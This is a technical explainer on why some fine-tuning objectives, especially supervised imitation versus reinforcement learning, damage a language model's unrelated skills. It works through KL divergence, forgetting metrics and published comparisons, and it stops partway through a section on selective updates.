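# Why some fine-tuning objectives damage unrelated skills and others do not

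## What does it mean for fine-tuning to damage an unrelated skill?

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a fairly small set of examples to make it better at one task, such as answering legal questions or calling software tools. Sometimes the fine-tuned model also gets worse at skills the examples didn't cover. For example, it may solve fewer mathematics problems, or write code that fails tests the original model's code passed. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

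Fine-tuning does not always damage unrelated skills, and the amount a model learns does not determine whether it will. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of one small model on the same questions by two different methods. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but one reduced performance on other tasks far more.

### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues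 with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, stops after giving the name and the dates of the two terms.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. The newest stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with a verifiable reward, where a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running tests on code.

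The mix of fine-tuning data has changed considerably. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 SFT examples in 2022, followed by RLHF on 31,000 prompts. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models and distil them into one.

Fine-tuning can begin at any point in this chain. Most people who fine-tune have no base model of their own, so they take somebody else's instruction-tuned model and train it further. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case because it is the most common. The starting model is the model as it was just before the fine-tuning in question, whatever training came earlier.

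### Who wrote the answers, and how much each one counts

Shenfeld and colleagues write the SFT loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer. The symbol $\pi_\beta$ stands for whoever wrote the answers: human annotators, a stronger model, anyone. Since a model produces an answer one token at a time, $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. So the pull is strongest exactly where the given answer departs from what the model would have written. (Developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the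 model learns to answer questions and not to predict them.)

The policy-gradient loss, the core of RL on language models, looks nearly the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The answers now come from $\pi$, the model itself. Each answer also has a weight $A(x,y)$, the advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more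 likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. SFT has no negative weights, since every answer in the data has a weight of +1.

These two differences can be separated. A developer can sample answers from the current model, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest with equal weight. This keeps RL's source of answers but removes its negative weights. Shenfeld and colleagues use such a variant to find out which difference matters.

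On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model during training ("policy" is the RL word for the model). Anything else is off-policy, though some data are closer to on-policy than others. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from a different and much larger model, answers sampled once from the starting model, answers sampled from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, and answers sampled from it at every step, as in RL. Answers from the starting model are on-policy for the first step and become more off-policy as training changes the model.

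### KL divergence, in both orders

Much of the argument about forgetting turns on how far a tuned model has moved from some other distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average runs over $P$, so swapping the two changes the result.

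Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. After fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{start},\text{tuned}) = 0.50\log\tfrac{0.50}{0.88} + 0.40\log\tfrac{0.40}{0.02} + 0 \approx -0.28 + 1.20 = 0.92,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned},\text{start}) = 0.88\log\tfrac{0.88}{0.50} + 0.02\log\tfrac{0.02}{0.40} + 0 \approx 0.50 - 0.06 = 0.44.$$

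Answer B makes most of the difference. The starting model gave it 40% of the time and the tuned model has all but dropped it. An average over the starting model's answers keeps running into B, while an average over the tuned model's answers hardly ever meets it. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start},\text{tuned})$ is therefore harsh on answers that the tuned model has abandoned and fairly mild on answers it has newly picked up. (Run the example backwards, with B rising from 2% to 40%, and the same measure gives only 0.44.)

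KL divergence also describes what the two training methods aim at. The SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta, \pi)$ plus a constant, the entropy of the given answers, so lowering one lowers the other. For RL, the standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$, and a few lines of algebra turn it into a KL divergence too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

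The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The target $\pi^*$ is the starting model's own distribution with the rewarded answers scaled up. In the example, if only C is correct and $\beta = 0.5$, C rises from 10% to about 45%, while A and B fall to about 31% and 24%, keeping their ratio of five to four. An SFT target doesn't depend on the starting model, because it is whatever the annotator wrote. So SFT and RL differ in their targets as well as in the order of the KL, which is easy to miss when papers write $\pi^*$ for both.

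The order of the arguments in a KL divergence matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target},\text{model})$ grows large when the model gives little probability to answers that are likely under the target, so minimizing it spreads the model's probability over all the target's likely answers. This makes SFT's objective mass-covering. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model},\text{target})$ is averaged over the model's own answers, so it can be small even if the model produces only one cluster of good answers and omits the rest. RL with a KL penalty is mode-seeking in this sense.

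The literature mostly calls these "forward" and "reverse" KL, but papers use "forward KL" for two different quantities. For Chen and colleagues, it is the SFT objective, which compares the model with its training target. Shenfeld and colleagues use it for $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start},\text{tuned})$, which compares the starting model with the tuned one and need not be minimised in training, and report that it predicts forgetting. The two quantities have different distributions in the first slot, so the fact that SFT minimises the first does not imply that it forgets least. "Mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" are safer names for the objectives, and "drift" is a safer name for $\mathrm{KL}(\text{start},\text{tuned})$, measured on prompts from the new task unless stated otherwise.

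### Gain, drop and the usual tests

Call the task that the fine-tuning is meant to improve the target task, $\mathcal{T}$, and write $\mathcal{A}(\pi,\mathcal{T})$ for a model's accuracy on it. Chen and colleagues define

$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{tuned}},\mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0,\mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{tuned}},\mathcal{T}'_j)\big],$$

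where $\mathcal{T}'_1,\dots,\mathcal{T}'_M$ are the other tasks. A negative drop means that the other tasks improved on average.

An average like this can hide a large loss on one task. With five other tasks, a drop of 20 points on one and no change on the rest averages to a drop of 4. The average also depends on which tasks are included. When Chen and colleagues train on instruction following, two of their five other tasks test safety behaviour, so their drop is not purely a loss of skill. Papers also use different units. Thede and colleagues report change relative to the starting model's score, so they would count a fall from 40% to 36% as a 10% loss, whereas the definition above counts it as a drop of 4 points.

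Studies of forgetting often use the same few benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge across many subjects with multiple-choice questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions that pass a set of tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Lambert places this kind of suite in an earlier era of evaluation, before harder reasoning and tool-use tests became standard, and none of these benchmarks would distinguish between today's best models. That matters less for studying forgetting, because the experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and most of the controlled ones use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

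Standard benchmarks can miss a lot of damage. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose scores on IFEval and a harder version of MMLU rose by less than 1% after training on legal data, while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. They propose defining forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, default behavior or reliability in following instructions. A company deploying a model has reason to care about all of these, but the definition includes changes, such as shorter answers, that one user would call damage and another an improvement. A narrower definition, a loss of performance on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, is easier to test. Calling this loss forgetting does not imply that the skill is gone from the network.

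### Where the problem came from

The phenomenon is much older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the first decade of work on it, which began with a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right. People forget more gradually when they learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one.

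French's review attributes the damage to the network's single set of shared weights, the adjustable numbers that store everything it has learned. Each weight helps store many sums, so training on new sums changes the weights that stored the old ones. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to cases it has never seen, so keeping every skill separate would remove much of what makes networks useful.

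Two results from that decade are still relevant to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost its old associations completely could often relearn them very quickly, so failing a test doesn't necessarily mean the associations were erased, though later work found cases where they were. McRae and Hetherington showed that in domains with a lot of internal regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference from later learning. Pretraining on web text resembles training on a very large sample of this kind, which may be part of why fine-tuned language models rarely collapse as the addition network did.

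In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to it in proportion. The method assumes that someone can list the old tasks, but a general-purpose language model has too many to list.

Work on making models safer and more helpful then gave the problem a second name. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) discusses the worry that alignment might impose a "tax" by making models weaker than raw ones. It tested this with a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, without using any reward. Small code-trained models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. People kept using the term anyway, especially once OpenAI's InstructGPT team reported losses on standard benchmarks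 after RLHF, and "alignment tax" now usually means such a loss.

### The candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some fine-tuning runs damage unrelated skills and others don't, and some of them are compatible. For example, training a model on answers it didn't write might do harm by causing drift, and drift might do harm by causing interference.

- Forgetting follows drift, so a method forgets little if it solves the new task while staying close to the starting model.
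- Off-policy answers pull the model towards text it would not have written, while its own answers make for smaller and more local changes.
- RL owes its advantage to the weighting of answers, and in particular to learning from wrong ones.
- Pressure from an imperfect reward makes the model give up qualities that the reward does not measure.
- The new task changes weights or internal features that the old skills also use.
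- The fine-tuning data contain too little of the old skills to hold them in place, and large training steps make this worse.

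## How much is lost in practice, and which skills lose most?

A model can lose many of the answers it used to get right while its benchmark score stays almost flat, because newly right answers cancel the lost ones. This may not matter much for addition, where one sum is about as good as another, but it matters for knowledge, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares almost 30 publicly released models with the models they started from, question by question, on about 100 sub-benchmarks.

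Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 12 of those 70 wrong and 10 of the other 30 right. Its score drops 2 points, to 68, although it has forgotten about one in six of the answers it originally got right.

Some of these changes are luck. On multiple-choice questions with $k$ options, the method assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. With four options a random pick is wrong three times out of four, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones, and the model really knew 60. After training it gets 32% of the questions wrong, so about 32% of the 10 lucky answers should turn wrong by chance alone. If $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the two accuracies, then

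$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\,0).$$

In the example, $F_{\text{chance}}$ is 0.10 × 0.32, or 3.2 questions in every 100. The same calculation gives 3.2 for the questions won, and subtracting 3.2 from each count leaves 8.8 lost and 6.8 won.

This correction is probably too small, because it treats a question the model guessed at before as no harder than average afterwards, and hard questions tend to stay hard. If the model guessed at exactly the same questions both times, three quarters of the 10 lucky answers would turn wrong, or 7.5 rather than 3.2. Two checks suggest that the error is modest in practice. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times, and counting only answers that agreed between runs gave much the same pattern. The second check is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion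 parameters that RL training seems to have changed very little. It lost 1.3% of questions and won 1.4%, so the noise can't be much larger than that, at least for a strong model.

### Losses by type of training

The table gives the corrected results as shares of all questions, not of the questions a model knew. "Reasoning training" means using SFT, RL or both to train a model to write out long reasoning before it answers.

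| Training | Released models | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, 3B to 32B | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
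| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, much data from several domains | OpenThinker 1 to 3, 7B and 32B | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
| The same, much data, mostly code | Nemotron code-reasoning models, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7% | 5.8–6.7% |
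| The same, much data, mostly mathematics | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low and one above 20% high. By that standard, most released models lose little, and less than the team expected from earlier experiments on forgetting. Most of the models with instruction tuning or reasoning training also gained more correct answers than they lost. Further pretraining on a domain reduces general ability about as much as the other methods do, but produces smaller gains.

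OpenMath2 is the worst case. Its starting model knew at most 54.5% of the answers, so a loss of 28.8% is more than half of what there was to lose. (The paper groups it with models that started from an instruction-tuned model, but the starting scores it reports are those of the raw Llama 3.1.)

Models trained on little data lost little, whatever their size, and the larger ones lost least. For example, s1.1 lost 7.7% at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Among models trained on a lot of data, losses ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8% for OpenMath2, so volume alone does not predict the loss among them. The breadth of the data seems to be a better predictor, because the models trained on only code or only mathematics lost the most.

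### Which skills go

Mathematics usually improves. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 7.3% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly only before instruction tuning, and 19.3% only after it. On problems that require a written-out answer, QwQ lost 1.1% and gained 54.8%.

The losses are heaviest in the groups the paper labels culture and knowledge. In instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of the culture questions and regained 3.9%, and it lost 20.6% of the knowledge questions. QwQ lost almost nothing in mathematics, but it lost 15.7% in culture and 13.2% in knowledge.

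These labels are broader than the tests behind them. Culture consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and knowledge includes a task on counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also showed base models a few worked examples before each question, because base models otherwise answer in unpredictable formats, but gave the tuned models only instructions. Some of the apparent loss between a base model and its tuned version may therefore come from removing the examples. That can't explain all of it, since the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 started from an instruction-tuned model and still lost 12.1% in culture, its largest loss in any group.

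### Lost skills that are really lost formats

OpenMath2's results in mathematics, its own subject, moved in opposite directions. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 16.5% on problems where the model writes out its answer, but the multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, fell from 30.5% to 15.0%. The two sets cover different material, and the second includes formal logic and econometrics. Still, the model probably scored lower because it often stopped answering in the form that the test requires, since such a large improvement in solving problems is unlikely to come with so large a loss in the ability to recognize the right answer.

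Harmon and colleagues saw this directly in other models. When the options were numbers, some code-reasoning models gave the number instead of the letter beside it. Others stored the correct answer in a Python variable and printed it, so a program searching for a letter found none. How a question is asked can matter as much. Qwen2.5-Coder seemed to forget a lot when it got the chat-style prompt without worked examples, but most of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the examples were included.

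A second language model read each response and extracted the answer, to check how much of the measured forgetting was due to answer format. This shrank the extreme values, especially for Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but did not change the overall pattern. So format explains part of the worst results but not forgetting in general.

A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. Reasoning training makes responses longer, and a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer scores zero even if its reasoning was correct. Most models in this comparison could write up to 32,768 tokens, which was enough. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models could write only 4,096, the most they support. One of them is Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and nobody has measured how much the limit contributed to its 21.4% loss. Its responses suggest that it followed the prompt poorly, and some include stretches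 of random text in several languages.

### What a model can do, and what it does by default

When a model stops answering with a letter as asked, it has lost something other than the knowledge the question was meant to test. CapTrack, the evaluation suite of Thede and colleagues, separates such losses by sorting measurements from 28 benchmarks into three groups: what a model can do under good prompting, what it tends to do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. For example, the suite includes the same mathematics question with and without a requirement to answer in valid JSON, a structured data format, and scores the JSON version only on whether the output has the right structure.

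Thede and colleagues trained models themselves rather than auditing released ones. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each on legal and on medical data. SFT used 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain. DPO used 126,000 preference pairs, 40% from the domain. Both methods used one pass through their data. The next table shows changes after SFT on the legal data, relative to the starting model's score and averaged over each family.

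| Measurement | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the key points of an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of responses | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes are in default behaviour, and not every user would count them as damage. The biggest fall, 54.9% for Gemma, is also debatable. It is a fall in how often the model attempts a response instead of refusing, on prompts from which the testers had cut the final 100 tokens, including the question. Refusing such prompts is not very helpful, but it hardly shows that the model has lost a skill.

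Other losses are harder to excuse. Performance in languages other than English fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models, but hardly at all in Gemma. The ability to follow earlier instructions across several turns of a conversation fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma. Citation quality fell by 4.6% to 8.2% in every family, mostly because models cited the wrong source rather than because they formatted the reference badly. Use of long documents and reading comprehension held up. Within knowledge, the losses were in mathematics and code, the reverse of the pattern in most released models, whose developers had usually trained for mathematics on purpose.

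Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and forgetting, except that smaller models lost more in citation. This seems to conflict with the s1.1 results. Part of the difference may come from counting individual questions, since weaker models guess more and an imperfect correction for guessing leaves more of that noise in their totals.

DPO did much less damage than SFT. With the same number of examples, share of domain data and learning rate (the size of each training step), average losses were about 2.5% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT. Weaker learning doesn't fully explain DPO's small losses. In the main runs, DPO raised scores on a legal benchmark more than SFT did for five of the seven models, though SFT did better on one of the medical tests. With DPO, multilingual performance still fell by about 9% in the worst-affected families, and Llama models became 7.1% worse at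 refusing unsafe requests.

Running DPO after SFT undid some of the damage. Llama's drop in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of key points went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Other experiments test directly whether skills that return this easily were ever lost.

A smaller trial used GRPO to fine-tune three mid-sized models, with a reward model trained for legal answers. Average losses were around 4%, closer to those from DPO than those from SFT, but Llama lost noticeably more of its ability to follow instructions and formats.

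### Merging the old model back in

If fine-tuning has cost a model some of its skills, an obvious repair is to average its weights with those of the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{start}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Harmon and colleagues tried this kind of merging on three models and got a small benefit from one. The first OpenThinker, mixed with 80% of its starting model, lost 3.6% of questions relative to that starting model and gained 4.6%. The same treatment failed on OpenThinker3, where the mixture lost 26.0% and often repeated words or numbers without ever reaching an answer. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with Qwen2.5 did not fully preserve either model's strengths.

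The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. The change was 1.8% of the size of the original weights in the first OpenThinker, just over 20% in OpenThinker3, and 87% in Qwen2.5-Coder. When two sets of weights are far apart, the point halfway between them may not be a working model. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and each merge combined only two models, while earlier work with better results often combined eight or more.

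Merging in the CapTrack experiments broke nothing, but it had a price. The more weight the starting model got, the more general skill survived and the less legal skill the merged model kept. Several more elaborate merging formulas gave the same trade on the Llama model. (Averaging has a better reputation as a remedy for losses from RLHF.)

### Losses without causes

Comparing released models can show that a loss occurred, but not why. OpenMath2 and OpenThinker3 differ in their starting models, their data, and probably the size of their training steps, so the gap between their losses cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

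Harmon and colleagues compared reasoning models trained by SFT with those trained by RL, found no systematic difference, and concluded that the objective matters less than the data. But the released RL models include both INTELLECT-2, which lost 1.3%, and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4%. With that much variation inside one group, the comparison could miss even a large effect of the objective, like the one Shenfeld and colleagues found in their controlled comparison.

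The apparent benefit of broad data is also uncertain. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3 and kept the models, methods and training settings the same, some skills suffered less and others more, with no consistent advantage for the general data. Even their matched comparison of SFT with DPO does not isolate the effect of the objective, because SFT trains on one answer to each prompt and DPO trains on a preferred and a rejected answer.

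## Why does imitating another model's answers usually cost more than reinforcement learning?

Training a model by SFT usually damages its other skills more than training it on the same questions by RL. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each task had between 10,000 and 13,000 training questions. They then measured the drop in other skills by testing each model on the two tasks it hadn't trained on, on MATH, and on two safety tests.

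For SFT, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the answers, and the team kept only the correct ones. For RL they used GRPO with five sampled answers per question. The table gives the gain and the drop in percentage points for the two larger models. (A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm, which matters for the ablations below.)

| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
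|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

After SFT on MMLU, the Llama model lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks. After GRPO, it improved more on MMLU and lost nothing on the others. On Countdown, GRPO produced more than twice the gain of SFT in both models, again with no loss on other tasks. SFT produced a clearly larger gain only on IFEval, so that comparison isn't quite fair to SFT, but 7 extra points of gain hardly explain 24 extra points of loss in the Llama model. The teacher was also a Llama, yet the Llama student lost more than the Qwen student with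 all three training tasks, so sharing a family with the teacher doesn't seem to protect a model.

The large drop in average scores seems to reflect more than weaker refusals on the safety tests, because SFT also lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. The Llama model began with a win rate of 41.6%. SFT lowered it to 23.5% after training on IFEval, 11.6% after MMLU and 0.0% after Countdown, while GRPO left it between 41.2% and 43.1%. Qwen began at 36.5% and fell to 22.5%, 19.9% and 0.4% under SFT, but never below 34.6% under GRPO. A win rate of zero probably means that the model had started to treat every request as a Countdown puzzle, not that it had lost all ability to converse.

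A different learning rate or batch size could change either method's result, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per task and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers for SFT, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. They plotted each trained model's score on the new task against its average score on six older benchmarks, then fitted a curve through the models within two points of the best available trade-off.

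With RL, performance on older skills stayed almost flat as the new-task score rose, for all three tasks. With SFT, it fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss of older skills. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some older skills up to a moderate score on the new task, then lost them quickly as the score rose further. In chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started out better but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

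The search covered up to 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for RL, which should have favoured SFT, since the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few. But none of the SFT runs used a learning rate below 0.00001, and some researchers attribute much of SFT's damage to steps that are too large.

### Removing one part of RL at a time

GRPO has three features that SFT lacks and that might protect old skills: an optional KL penalty, advantage weights and freshly sampled answers.

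The KL penalty is the easiest possible cause to test, since RL can be run without it. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty and found a similar trade-off between gains on the target task and drops on other tasks, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their RL runs on language models, so it can't explain the flat curves in those runs.

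REINFORCE, in the form Chen and colleagues used, has no advantage estimate. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the algorithm makes right answers more likely and makes no update on wrong ones. Models trained this way on MMLU or Countdown forgot as little as those trained with GRPO. This may be partly because they learned less. The Llama model gained 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO.

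The IFEval results are less clear. The Llama model gained about the same from both algorithms, but it lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. The Qwen model lost 2.9 points while gaining 5.7, a larger loss per point gained than with SFT, which lost 5.6 and gained 24.2. So the advantage estimate may well help with instruction following, even if it doesn't explain the difference between RL and SFT on the other two tasks.

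Shenfeld and colleagues tested the source of the answers and the use of wrong answers together, by training on the chemistry task with four objectives. GRPO uses the model's own answers and learns from the wrong ones. A simpler version, which they call 1–0 Reinforce, uses the model's own answers but trains only on the right ones. SFT uses right answers from another model. The fourth objective, SimPO, uses right and wrong answers from other models, and trains the model to make the right one more likely by a margin:

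$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_{\text{right}}\mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x) - 1\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Models trained on their own answers, with GRPO or 1–0 Reinforce, forgot little, while those trained on other models' answers, with SFT or SimPO, forgot much more. This suggests that RL's advantage does not come from training on wrong answers, since SimPO also uses them and 1–0 Reinforce does not.

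This result comes from one task and one model, and SimPO may not represent every method that learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers. DPO, another such method, did far less damage than SFT in the CapTrack experiments. DPO may do less damage because its loss measures each answer's probability relative to the starting model, which SimPO's loss does not.

### How recent the answers have to be

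Chen and colleagues tested whether SFT does harm because the answers come from something other than the model being trained. If so, a model should be able to train safely on its own answers, however old. In their method, Self-SFT, the starting model writes five answers to each question, and the developer discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The next table shows the drops for the two smallest models.

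| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT on the 70B model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| | Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT on the 70B model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT helped with IFEval, but on MMLU it did more damage than training on the larger model's answers. The training set contains at most five answers to each question, and two passes through it make those particular wordings more likely. The model can therefore move a long way from its original distribution, even though it is trained only on correct answers it wrote itself.

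Having the model write new answers before each pass through the data largely prevents forgetting. Chen and colleagues call this Iterative-SFT and tested it with both sizes of Qwen on IFEval and MMLU. They trained until the model matched ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, and found mild forgetting or none. SFT on answers a model had written during an earlier GRPO run also worked quite well, with slightly less gain and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Both methods are useful in practice because they avoid generating new answers at every training step, which takes a lot of compute.

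Answers from another model may still do harm of their own. The 2026 paper *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* traces much of this harm to "confident conflicts", tokens in the training answers to which the model gives a low probability while being nearly certain of some other token. Supervised fine-tuning data contain a significant cluster of these tokens, which is absent from the model's own samples because the model would rarely write them. In a pilot experiment, leaving the most extreme of them out of the loss reduced the damage to general abilities.

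Style could also cause harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a simplified model in which every demonstration is correct, but learning its style still disrupts earlier predictions. Neither explanation accounts for the damage from Self-SFT, because the model wrote those answers in its own style and they contained few confident conflicts.

### The dispute over selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they give a different reason in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its earlier best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered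 the model's score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. A text-only model showed the same pattern on GSM8K and medical exam questions.

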